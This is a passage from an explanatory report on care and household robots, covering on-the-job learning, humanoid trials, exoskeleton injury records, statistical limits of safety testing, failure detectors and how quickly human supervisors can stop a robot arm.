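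The robot also made more than twice as many espressos and folded more than twice as many button-up shirts per hour as it had after demonstrations alone, and it failed about half as often. Folding button-up shirts remained the only task on which it succeeded less than 90% of the time. In longer runs, it made coffee for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

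These are substantial improvements, because the comparison started from the same model and demonstrations. But the company tested its own product, on two arms fixed in one place, and people had to judge the attempts and reset the scene between them. A 90% success rate is adequate for folding shirts, since somebody can refold the failures, but it would be poor for carrying hot drinks to people who cannot move out of the way.

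### Whether the robot learns while it works

In Recap, Amin and colleagues collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model and then put the new version on the robot. The robot's policy does not change between updates, so it does not learn as it works. Each round of retraining starts again from the original general model, because they found that this helped to prevent the behaviour from drifting. The robot may improve considerably after an update, including on garments that only other robots have handled.

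A later method does allow learning on the job in the strict sense. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the large model stays frozen and a much smaller network on the robot learns to edit its movements. The small network receives a compressed summary of the large model's internal state, together with the movement ã that the large model proposes. Training favours the movement a with the highest value of

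Q(a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where Q estimates how well the attempt will turn out and the second term is a penalty for departing from the proposal. A large β keeps the robot close to what the frozen model would have done, while a small one lets it experiment more. The small network updates itself hundreds of times a second, so behaviour can change after a single attempt.

The company used it on the hardest part of each of four tasks: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a network cable and a power cord. Xu and colleagues report that success at inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%. Training on the network cable took two hours, including only 15 minutes of attempts. Afterwards, half of the robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration.

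None of these jobs involves a person's body, and a human supervisor still marked every attempt as a success or failure. In a home, somebody would have to do this, or the robot would need a reliable way to do it itself. It is easier to check that a plug is in a socket than that a wash was comfortable. The penalty limits how far a movement departs from the proposal but not how much force the robot uses, so the robot would still need a separate force limit.

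For now, robots in ordinary use will probably improve mainly through updates. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers upload recordings, adapt its models and run them on remote servers. A manufacturer could change how a robot behaves by updating its model on a server, without anyone touching the robot.

Advertising tends to blur this difference. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) quotes a vice-president of the Chinese company GigaWorld, who says its household robot "keeps learning through daily use". He also says the company will collect data, with users' consent, to find faults and develop upgrades. He seems to be describing updates from the company more than a robot that changes by itself at home.

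### Chores, patrols and deliveries

GigaWorld announced in June 2026 that it would lend 100 humanoid robots to ordinary households free of charge, starting in the third quarter. More than 2,000 people wrote to ask about joining, including a couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning. The company's promotional video shows the robot making a bed, cooking eggs with tomatoes, cleaning a toilet and hanging up laundry. The company says that the robot does these tasks independently, copes with deliberate disruption and adjusts when somebody moves the furniture. It made these claims before the trial, and viewers cannot tell from a promotional video how often the robot fails.

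In August 2026, a wheeled humanoid robot from X Square was working in a nursing home in Shenzhen. It delivered supplies to set places, folded clothes, tidied tabletops and chatted with residents, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article relies largely on the home's vice-president and on companies. It gives no success rates and does not mention whether the robot worked autonomously or was teleoperated. Other robots at the home recited poetry, played Chinese chess and led tai chi. The vice-president considered robots especially useful for companionship.

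Since July 2026, the company donut robotics has been testing its humanoid, cinnamon, in one nursing home run by Charm Care in Japan. Its press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), describes the patrol functions as complete. The companies are only beginning to develop a more ambitious function, in which the robot would go to a resident who presses the call button and help with the request. The release says that residents responded positively, but it also calls vision-language-action models an early-stage technology. Neither company is a neutral source on the trial, because Charm Care is investing 300 million yen in donut robotics.

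Enactic, another Japanese company, openly planned to rely on human operators. In trials planned from summer 2026, operators were to control its robot Ena remotely to do laundry, clear trays and restock supplies. Success at these tasks would mainly show what an operator can do through the robot.

### NEO and the person in the headset

NEO, made by the American company 1X, is a household humanoid rather than a specialised care robot. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025 and did not see it complete any task on its own. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did.

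SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test, possibly the same one. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled the robot throughout, so these problems cannot all come from too little learning. They suggest that the robot's body and the remote-control equipment also limit it.

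1X intends NEO to work alone by default, using its own trained model, and its videos show the robot watering a plant and carrying a cup to the kitchen. SMARTmania reports that the first owners' robots will do only basic tasks by themselves and that cooking will be blocked. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of a basic task and says tasks longer than 30 seconds are probably too much for the robot. For anything harder, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot. 1X uses data from those sessions to train its model, so NEO too improves largely through the manufacturer.

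The company's chief executive had said that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by the new hands, which had touch sensors and force control, but thought the robot still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. As late as 25 October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a headset.

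Figure, another American maker of humanoids, has tested its robots on household tasks in 30 homes they had not been in before. By the company's own figures, they completed 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. At 56% per task, a robot with three such tasks to do would finish all three only about 18% of the time, if success on one did not affect the others.

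### Towels before people

These robots all handle objects, patrol or keep people company. The products that work on or close to the body, such as Hug, the Lokomat and Obi, run fixed programs, some with rule-based adaptation. So among robots in use or on trial in care, the most flexible ones seem to do the work that involves the least bodily contact.

Simple robots, like flexible ones, also do work that doesn't involve touching people. SoftBank Robotics America (2026) says that nearly 100 American senior living communities use more than 100 of its floor-cleaning robots every day.

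The dressing policies and AIREC are partial counter-examples, since both have handled volunteers in laboratories. But each dressing policy did only one job, and AIREC turned people with a calculated motion, so neither is an example of a general-purpose model handling a frail person.

The harm a failed attempt could do explains this more convincingly than weak arms. The robot that learned to keep a collar facing up had 1,200 tries at one T-shirt, and its failures were useful training data. Nobody could pull a sleeve onto a frail person's arm 1,200 times for the same purpose, and simulated cloth is still a poor substitute. Weak arms are at most a partial explanation, since by the maker's figures NEO can lift 70 kilograms, more than AIREC can, though it can carry only 25.

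Demand may also draw developers towards chores, since a robot that did them well would save staff time even if it never touched a patient. In *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*, Müller reports an estimate from the Fraunhofer research institute IPA that nurses spend about 15% of their working time on logistics. The institute is working with the Berlin hospital Charité and a robot maker to adapt a robot to check stocks, open drawers and fetch supplies. The robot may also read stories to patients and measure their heart rate without touching them.

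Employers usually treat folding laundry and clearing trays as low-skill work, so by the rule of thumb, fixed programs should do these chores. Companies are instead using some of the largest trained models in robotics, or human operators, because every basket of laundry is different. Physical Intelligence's robot came close to its highest success rate on T-shirts and shorts after training on demonstrations alone, but it still had difficulty with button-up shirts after practice.

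A robot that doesn't touch people can still be dangerous if it falls. Besides NEO's stumble at the dishwasher, SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December, apparently after its operator disconnected. X Square's robot moves on wheels, which should make such a collapse less likely. The cinnamon robot that Charm Care's residents have met walks on two legs and is about 170 centimetres tall.

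## How the designs fail and how much testing shows it

A humanoid's fall is obvious, but other faults in a care robot can go unnoticed for weeks. The controller's design affects how a fault shows, whether it recurs and how engineers can repair it.

### What goes wrong in each design

A fixed program carries out its plan even if the world has changed since somebody wrote it. A more flexible system can fail the same way wherever it relies on a stored value. The feeding robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) finds the eater's mouth by camera and, after the first successful bite, reuses that position to save time. If the eater then slumps, the spoon keeps going to the old position until he presses a button for a new measurement.

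A frozen policy always outputs some movement, even in a situation its training barely covered, and a wrong movement can look as smooth as a right one. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that changed lighting, new textures or rare combinations of objects can make vision-language-action models much less reliable. The Carnegie Mellon dressing policy, which failed far more often on people than on a mannequin, output only gripper movements, so it could not signal a likely failure beforehand.

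A robot that learns on the job can start well and get worse. Its behaviour may drift through many small changes, or new learning may overwrite an old skill. It can also learn from misleading feedback, as a calculation with LinUCB, the rule that chooses the Washington feeding arm's fork movements, shows. With α and λ both set to 1, if movement A has picked up banana in 9 of 10 tries and movement B in 6 of 10, A scores 9/11 + 1/√11 = 1.12 and B scores 0.85, so the robot uses A. If a bolt then works loose and leaves the fork off-centre, five misses in a row lower A's score to 9/16 + 1/√16 = 0.81, and the robot switches to B. It has recorded the misses as evidence of how well A picks up banana, although the loose bolt caused them. If a carer tightens the bolt at that point, one failure of B is enough to bring A back, but a few early successes with B could keep the robot on the worse movement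 for longer.

| Design | How the failure shows | Does it repeat? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Usually at once, as a correct movement in the wrong place | Yes, as long as the mismatch lasts | Change the step or add a measurement, then retest what depends on it |
| Frozen policy | Often only when the task goes wrong | Usually in similar situations, less reliably if the policy draws actions at random | Collect examples, retrain, and check that old skills survived |
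| Learning on the job | Often as a gradual decline that nobody can date | Perhaps not on another robot, which has learned from different events | Return to a saved version, remove the bad data and correct the feedback |

The last repair works only if the maker has kept old versions and a log of what the robot learned from. With LinUCB, engineers can delete five false failures from a record. Once a large network has trained on them, their effect is spread over many parameters, and usually the only practical way to remove it is to go back to an earlier version.

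### Injuries on record

Injury reports can't yet show which design is safest, because the products that work on people's bodies are programmed machines, not learning ones. There is more evidence on how programmed machines hurt people, especially powered exoskeletons, motorised leg braces that help people with paralysis stand and walk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices, and its *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists 17 on powered exoskeletons for 2021 to 2025. Bone fracture is the most frequent injury, with six reports, and separate categories for limb and hip fractures contain three more entries. Seven of the 17 reports identify no problem with the device or its use, and four give too little information about the device problem. None of the listed device problems is specifically a software fault. The database does not give the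 number of users, so these counts don't give an injury rate. Lifeward's *ReWalk Important Safety Information* reports fractures in less than 4% of users of the company's exoskeleton.

Case reports give more detail about causes. *Description of two fractures during the use of a powered exoskeleton* (van Herpen, van Dijsseldonk and colleagues, 2019) describes two people who each broke a shinbone. A 47-year-old woman's exoskeleton shut down unexpectedly, probably pushing her joints out of line with the machine's, and her left shinbone broke. A 39-year-old man's shinbone broke without any particular incident beforehand.

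Poor alignment also seems to cause injuries in stationary walking trainers such as the Lokomat. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, reviewed 50 studies with 985 people and found more than 169 adverse events related to the devices. Most affected the skin and soft tissue, where cuffs and harnesses press and rub. They consider misalignment between the robot's joints and the patient's a likely cause of the injuries to muscles, bones and joints. If the knee shifts away from the machine's axis, the motor keeps bending the leg around that axis, which resembles following a plan that no longer fits the world. But braces fitted badly at the start would have the same effect, and the review does not separate the two causes.

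*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* mentions three falls by two people, which the original study attributed to "mechanical programming errors". An overhead tether caught them each time. Other problems had remedies unrelated to the controller. During *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, two people had heel fractures linked to their first standing and stepping in the machine. The bones may already have been broken, so the researchers added foot X-rays to the entry tests, and no further device-related fractures occurred.

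None of these cases clearly shows a machine continuing its plan after a person has departed from it. A better example comes from a Moscow tournament in July 2022, where a chess-playing robot took one of a seven-year-old boy's pieces, then grabbed his finger as he tried to make his move, and broke it. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes four adults struggling to free him. According to International Business Times, the boy moved before the robot had finished, and an official of the Russian chess federation said he had apparently violated the safety rules by not waiting.

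If that account is right, the robot's sequence was safe only if the opponent waited. Relying on that was a weak safeguard with a seven-year-old, and it would be no better with someone who has dementia. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the robot had appeared at many previous events without incident, but games in which the opponent waited don't test what happens when one doesn't.

### What harmless trials can rule out

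Even a perfect record leaves room for a surprisingly high rate of harm. If each trial causes harm with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So the bound, with 95% confidence, is

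p ≈ 3/n

In the campus study of the Washington arm, the robot picked up 137 bites. Even if people had eaten all of them without harm, this would rule out only harm rates above about 2% per bite (3/137). The table applies the rule to someone who takes 90 bites a day, about 30 per meal.

| Harmless bites | Highest rate still possible | At that rate, one harm about every | Time one person needs to eat them |
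|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 2.2% | half a day | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 11 days | 33 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 111 days | 333 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 years | 91 years |

One harm in 111 days would be an excellent rate if the harm were a smear of yoghurt on the cheek, but a terrible one if it were choking. If a single harm occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test must be extended to about 47,000 bites to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

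Park and colleagues' robot has one of the longer records among research feeding arms. They report roughly 2,000 feedings in their conclusion, but the tests they describe individually add up to only about 1,200. If none caused harm, 2,000 feedings would rule out harm rates above 0.15%, and 1,200 would rule out rates above 0.25%. A rate of 0.25% would mean one harm every four or five days.

### Bites that are too much alike

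The rule assumes independent trials, but bites from one meal share an eater, a chair, a plate and the light in the room. Statisticians often correct for such similarity by replacing n with a smaller effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of bites per person and ρ measures how similar one person's bites are in risk, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The 137 bites on campus came from six people, so m is about 23. If ρ is only 0.1, the effective number of bites falls to about 43 and the bound rises to 7%.

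If the danger depends entirely on the person, for example on how well they swallow, then ρ is 1 and the test counts as only six trials. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39%. So even if all six people ate a meal unharmed, the robot could still harm more than a third of its users at their first meal. Lowering this limit would require testing more people, because more bites by the same six would barely change it.

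Of the feedings that Park and colleagues list, 428 went to the first author, who had no disability. The eight people with motor impairments they later recruited had no difficulty eating the chosen foods. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that hundreds of harmless feedings provide very little evidence of how safe the robot is for people who choke easily.

A count of harmless trials is also reliable only if someone notices every harm. In the exoskeleton trial *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation*, a participant with no feeling in either leg broke a heel bone, and the researchers could not determine when the break had happened or which of the trial's walking devices was involved. Harms may also go unreported. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found that only 36 of 87 studies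 gave any information on adverse effects.

### After an update

Harmless trials are evidence about the controller that was running at the time. If engineers change one stored position in a fixed program, they can often work out which tests to repeat. Retraining can change every parameter of a policy, so engineers can't assume that a movement that was safe last month is unchanged. If a maker retrained its policy every month, one user would eat about 2,700 bites with each version. Even if all of them were harmless, they could rule out only rates of harm above about 0.11%.

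Selling many robots helps with this. A hundred users with the same frozen policy eat 9,000 bites a day, so they would reach 30,000 in less than four days. They would also differ more from each other than six people on a campus. But these users would be testing the new version during their own meals. A maker could reduce the risk to them by first running the update in simulation, to the extent that the simulator is realistic, and then giving it to a few users.

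Combining test results from many robots helps much less when the robots learn on the job. After a few weeks, a hundred of them may be running a hundred slightly different controllers, so their combined count of harmless bites doesn't describe any one of them exactly. Each robot also keeps changing while its own count grows, so if the rule were applied strictly, no one could ever declare such a robot tested.

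### Learning from a tested set

The main reply to this objection is that a robot can learn which movement to use without learning any new movements. The Washington arm only chooses among seven fork movements, which stay the same whatever it learns. Testers can examine all seven before the robot goes into use. If movement k causes harm at rate p_k and the robot uses it for a share w_k of bites, the overall rate is

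w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₇p₇

Because the shares add up to 1, the overall rate can't exceed the largest of the seven rates. Learning changes only the shares, so if every movement is safe enough, any mixture of them is too. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 for each movement would take 7 × 30,000 = 210,000 harmless bites. The results would still hold after an update to the learning rule, as long as the movements stay the same.

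This is a good argument for a learner that chooses motions from a short list over one that creates its own. Physical Intelligence's small network, which adjusts movements generated by a larger model, stays close to tested behaviour but can still produce an untested movement.

However, harm depends partly on when the robot makes a movement, which the argument leaves out by using a single p_k for each movement. For example, a stabbing movement might injure someone once in 1,000 times when the eater's hand is near the plate, and never otherwise. If hands were near the plate in 1% of the tests, the movement would appear to cause harm once in 100,000 times. A learning robot might later find that this movement works best with finger food, for which people often reach towards the plate. If it then used the movement only when a hand was nearby, the rate of harm would be a hundred times higher than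 in testing, even though the movement had not changed. Testers would have to examine each movement in each kind of situation, or a separate written rule would have to forbid any stab while a hand is near.

A force limit cannot prevent choking, because food can block someone's windpipe without pressing on the fork. The limit of 1 newton near the face prevents a hard push against the lips or teeth, but the robot may still deliver food, gently and accurately, while the person is chewing or about to laugh. Henry Evans has quadriplegia, cannot speak and has difficulty swallowing, so Park and colleagues used yoghurt and made sure he sat upright. They also suggest that feeding robots may need an alarm that calls a carer, since some people could not clear their throat or call for help themselves.

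### A learned detector for programmed motions

Park and colleagues programmed their feeding robot's motions in advance and trained a separate program on recordings to monitor the scooping and feeding. The robot was a PR2, a large wheeled machine with two arms. It held the bowl in one hand and the spoon or fork in the other. Cameras located the food and the person's mouth, and software adjusted the motions to fit.

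The idea is that a normal bite produces a typical pattern of sound, force and arm position, which a fault disturbs. *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version that first learned this pattern from normal feedings. During each new feeding, it estimated how far the motion had progressed and how well the sensor readings fitted that stage. A second trained model used both values to detect whether something was wrong. For example, a loud bang while the spoon was entering the mouth would count as abnormal and make the arm withdraw. The later version also estimated which of 12 common types of fault had occurred. After an alarm, the arm returned to its starting position, keeping the spoon level.

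To test the earlier detector, five people without disabilities caused faults on purpose by pushing the arm, making loud noises or refusing to open their mouths. The detector distinguished these faulty runs from normal ones better than the team's previous versions did. But the researchers had removed 14 unusual recordings by hand, and staged faults may be easier to detect than real ones, such as a coughing fit.

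The later robot failed in 16 of 444 feedings (3.6%) when the first author tested it, and some of these failures were false alarms. The team then made the detector less sensitive for the study with eight disabled people, because a researcher was always ready to press the stop button. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts to feed them, and the one failure came from an accidental press of the on-screen stop button. This is evidence that the programmed motions work, but it gives little evidence that the detector would protect someone eating alone.

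### Detecting when a trained policy is about to fail

Similar detectors for trained policies have multiplied since 2025. They usually calculate a score at each step and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) set the threshold from successful runs, using a method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, the threshold is the highest score recorded across 19 successful runs. A 20th successful run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the highest score of all, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%. The method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, and the 5% rate may not hold on a new task.

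Designers also have to decide what should count as a warning. One candidate is an unfamiliar camera image, though *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a scene can look different without causing a failure. A new tablecloth, for example, need not affect how the robot picks up a cup. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* therefore requires two signs together, an unfamiliar scene and high uncertainty about the next action. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two signals does. If two independent signals each caught 80% of failures and gave a false alarm in 10% of good runs, requiring both would catch 64% of failures, with false alarms in 1% of good runs. Accepting either would catch 96% of failures, with false alarms in 19% of good runs.

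Podolinsky and colleagues try to control both false alarms and missed failures. Their detector reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model and learns from what those signals look like shortly before a failure. Its alarm threshold must meet two targets, a maximum share of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If no threshold can meet both, the method gives none, so an engineer learns this before anyone relies on the alarm. For most targets, the method gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs.

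In the runs with a threshold, both targets (a limit on false alarms and a minimum for timely detection) held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit held in 40 to 86% of runs, depending on the target, and the minimum held in 57 to 90%. An older method that limits only false alarms stayed within its limit on new tasks in at most 21% of runs.

Detection was much less impressive, particularly on a real robot. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

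| Setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with a whole skill left out of training | 68% | 39% |
| Real robot, with one of eight tasks left out | 48% | 26% |

Random alarms would average at most 20% on this measure, so the detector was only slightly better than chance on new tasks with the real robot. Most of the other detectors tested did worse on those tasks. This matters because a frozen policy most needs a warning in unfamiliar situations. A Google model labelled the time of each failure from video, so the figures also depend on the accuracy of those labels.

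For the targets they tested, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that an alarm is a true failure at least 58 to 71% of the time. This sounds useful for a care home, but the share depends on how common failures are. By Bayes' rule it is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of attempts that fail, β the share of failures caught and α the false-alarm rate. Suppose a much better detector caught 90% of harmful bites with 10% false alarms, and one bite in 1,000 was harmful. Then only 0.9% of alarms would be true. Someone eating 90 bites a day would get nine false alarms a day and a true one about every 12 days. The safer the robot already is, the lower the false-alarm rate must be before anyone will tolerate the detector.

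These detectors also do not look for harm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) defines a failure as not completing the task, such as missing an object. By that definition, putting food into the mouth of someone who has not yet swallowed the last bite counts as a success. A detector for care would need examples of distress, choking or pain, which researchers cannot deliberately cause in order to collect data.

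The robot also needs something safe to do after an alarm. In one demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, the arm paused before it could miss a toy mushroom, moved towards it and carried on, but they did not measure how often such corrections work. A feeding arm can usually pull back, but a lifting robot with a person halfway between bed and chair cannot simply stop or reverse. In the first case that van Herpen and colleagues describe, an unexpected shutdown probably led to the broken leg.

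## Who supervises the robot

Somebody has to deal with the failures that automatic detectors miss. In a laboratory, this is usually a researcher with a hand near a stop button. In a care home or a private flat, it is the care recipient, a carer in the room, a carer supervising several robots, or a remote operator.

### What each supervisor can see

The care recipient can feel things nobody else can, such as a pinching strap or food they have not swallowed yet. But someone lying face down cannot see the robot arm, and someone with quadriplegia may have only one slow way to send a command. The man who used the Washington arm at home could judge when to take over, but he knew the system well.

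A carer in the room sees the whole scene and can move a plate or support an elbow. But if she has to watch all the time, the robot saves her very little work. A carer in charge of several machines sees each of them only part of the time.

A remote operator, like those who control some household humanoids, sees only what the cameras show, and both the picture and the stop command take time to travel. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out a plan for testing a wireless stop system, including what happens if the connection is lost while the robot is moving. Engineers would measure delays, lost data and how long the humanoid takes to reach a stable posture. A remotely supervised robot needs to be able to respond safely on its own when it loses contact with its supervisor.

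| Supervisor | Best placed to notice | Main obstacle to a quick stop |
|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | Pain, fear, food not yet swallowed | Limited movement or speech, or no view of the arm |
| Carer in the room | Bad posture, misplaced objects, signs of distress | Wandering attention, busy hands |
| Carer in charge of several machines | A robot that has halted, a person who calls out | Usually looking elsewhere |
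| Remote operator | Whatever is in front of the cameras | Delay, blind spots, lost connection |

The robot's design affects how hard it is to supervise. If the robot runs a fixed program, the supervisor can learn its motion within a few meals. She then has to notice when the situation no longer fits that motion. She can do much of this before the arm moves by checking the chair, the bowl and the person's posture.

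A trained policy has no stored path to check its movements against, so the supervisor sees the start of an unfamiliar movement and has to judge whether the rest will be harmless. When a dressing robot lifts its gripper, for example, it may be freeing the sleeve or about to snag it. In *Tractably Adaptable Food Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Gordon (2023) says he thinks people need generally predictable motion for comfort, even if the robot is guaranteed to be safe. He gives this as a reason, besides easier testing, for letting a feeding robot choose only from a short list of movements.

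When a robot learns on the job, someone also has to review what has changed. If the robot chooses among seven fork movements, a carer could read a short list of changes, such as "Switched to the tilted stab for banana after four misses with the vertical stab", and reject any that seem wrong. Changes to a large network don't produce a list like this, so the reviewer would have to repeat tests and watch the results.

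### A second and a half

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards someone's face at 10 centimetres a second, and the first sign of trouble comes when it is 15 centimetres away. The supervisor has 1.5 seconds to notice the problem, decide to stop the arm and press the button before the arm touches the face.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the response into the same three steps. For the hand's movement to the button they use a formula known as Fitts' law:

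time = c × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from hand to button, S is the size of the button, and c is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With c at 0.1 and a 5-centimetre button, a hand 5 centimetres away takes 0.06 seconds to reach it, and a hand 40 centimetres away takes 0.31. The robot's arm travels 2.5 centimetres in the extra time, and a carer holding a cup also has to put it down.

In a pilot experiment, nine men watched a robot arm move to the same point and back 20 to 30 times in each trial. Three times the arm went too far, and they hit an emergency button. They took about 0.4 seconds to react when the arm moved at 15 centimetres a second and 0.25 seconds at 45, because a fast overshoot is easier to see. At 10 centimetres a second, people might take longer than 0.4 seconds. The men had practised, expected the overshoots and knew exactly where the arm should stop. A supervisor could know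 where the arm should stop under a fixed program, but often not under a trained policy.

Helander and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the robot's movement was more surprising. People pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it came towards them instead. They pressed stop after 0.53 seconds on average, and a response two standard deviations slower than average took 1.42 seconds.

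| Response | Time | Travel at 10 cm/s | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, expecting an overshoot | 0.4 s | 4 cm | 11 cm |
| Surprised, average | 0.53 s | 5.3 cm | 9.7 cm |
| Surprised, slow | 1.42 s | 14.2 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Average, after a one-second glance away | 1.53 s | 15.3 cm | none |

The arm also needs time to stop. If t is the supervisor's response time, s the arm's stopping time and d the distance to the face, the highest speed that avoids contact is roughly

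v = d / (t + s)

With a slow response of 1.42 seconds and a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, a supervisor can stop the arm before contact from 15 centimetres away if it moves no faster than 9.9 centimetres a second. From 5 centimetres away, the limit falls to 3.3 centimetres a second. The Washington arm could approach at 12. At the lips the distance is zero, so a supervisor cannot prevent contact at any speed, and only a force limit can make it gentle.

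A spoken command can be slower still. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues gave users of a feeding arm a voice control that required every command to begin "Alexa, ask the robot to". Adding "stop" makes six words, which take 2.4 seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. The arm would travel 24 centimetres in that time. For safety, the researchers relied instead on a protective zone around the face in the software, a low force threshold on the fork, and an operator sitting beside the robot.

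Even a supervisor with nothing else to do may hesitate to stop the robot. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a session in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people held stop buttons. One button holder pressed hers when the arm came close to a dancer's thigh. She said afterwards that she had worried about spoiling the dancer's enjoyment and had not been sure she had pressed the button properly. A carer might similarly hesitate to interrupt a meal, particularly if the robot is a nuisance to restart. Makers can reduce this problem by making the robot quick to restart and letting carers practise with the button.

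Automatic stops can be much faster. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a camera system stopped an industrial arm when someone walked into a danger zone. On average, the arm stopped less than 86 milliseconds after the system reported the person. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels less than a centimetre in that time, but detecting the person takes additional time. A feeding or washing robot could not use quite the same rule, because the person is always within reach. It would need limits on force, speed and direction.

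### Watching a machine that is usually right

The reaction times above come from people who were paying attention. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review mostly about pilots, cites several studies showing that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. As a machine improves, its supervisors have less to notice and begin to trust it too much.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others checked boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for three rounds, but in the fourth it missed five defects. The students who checked boards after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone, so they overlooked about twice as many.

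Both groups took their time and uncovered nearly all of each board. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students who followed the robot put less mental effort into looking. If this also happens in care, a manager could not tell from a carer's gaze whether she was really supervising. The comparison is imperfect because a person receiving care, unlike a circuit board, can cough or cry out. The students could also work at their own pace, and they worked for far less time than a care home shift.

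Making the robot less reliable would not solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a system failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. It also reports that people are more likely to overtrust a system when nobody explains why it acts as it does, which is a disadvantage for trained policies. The evidence on reliability is mixed, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was.

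One person can still supervise several machines if mistakes in the work do little harm. The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’* describes an eldercare centre in Beijing that opened in March 2026 with three massage robots and a heat-treatment machine. A therapist there said that one person can operate three or four robots at once. The massage robots use cameras to find the right points on the body. A 71-year-old client said that a doctor had set the robot to the lowest intensity for her.

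Suppose the therapist watches four machines in turn for five seconds each. Each machine then goes unwatched for 15 seconds at a time, long enough for an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second to travel a metre and a half. A sudden fault has only a one in four chance of happening on the machine she is watching. The arrangement depends on preset limits and on clients who lie still and can call out. It would not work for feeding people who choke easily.

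The centre has used 43 robots, including a pancake machine, and officials said that about ten had been withdrawn for changes after feedback from users. The Straits Times gives no safety reason for the withdrawals, but they still show a useful form of supervision, because people decided what to change and took the machines out of service to do it. A robot that learned on the job would change while still in use. The account comes mostly from the centre's operator, officials and suppliers, so it is weak evidence about how well the supervision works.

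With ordinary staffing, carers could not watch all the robots if every resident had one. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) describes an American senior community where the assisted-living section had at least one carer per ten residents, slightly more than is typical. The independent-living section, with 85 flats, had one carer in the evening and one on call at night.

### Hazards that leave time to act

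A person can spot hazards that are visible before the robot starts or that develop over several seconds, such as a slumped posture, a drink that is too hot, a sleeve that is beginning to catch, or growing distress. Choking also requires a person to help, because stopping the robot's arm does not clear the airway. A learning robot's performance may decline too slowly for anyone in the room to notice, so somebody has to compare records from different weeks.

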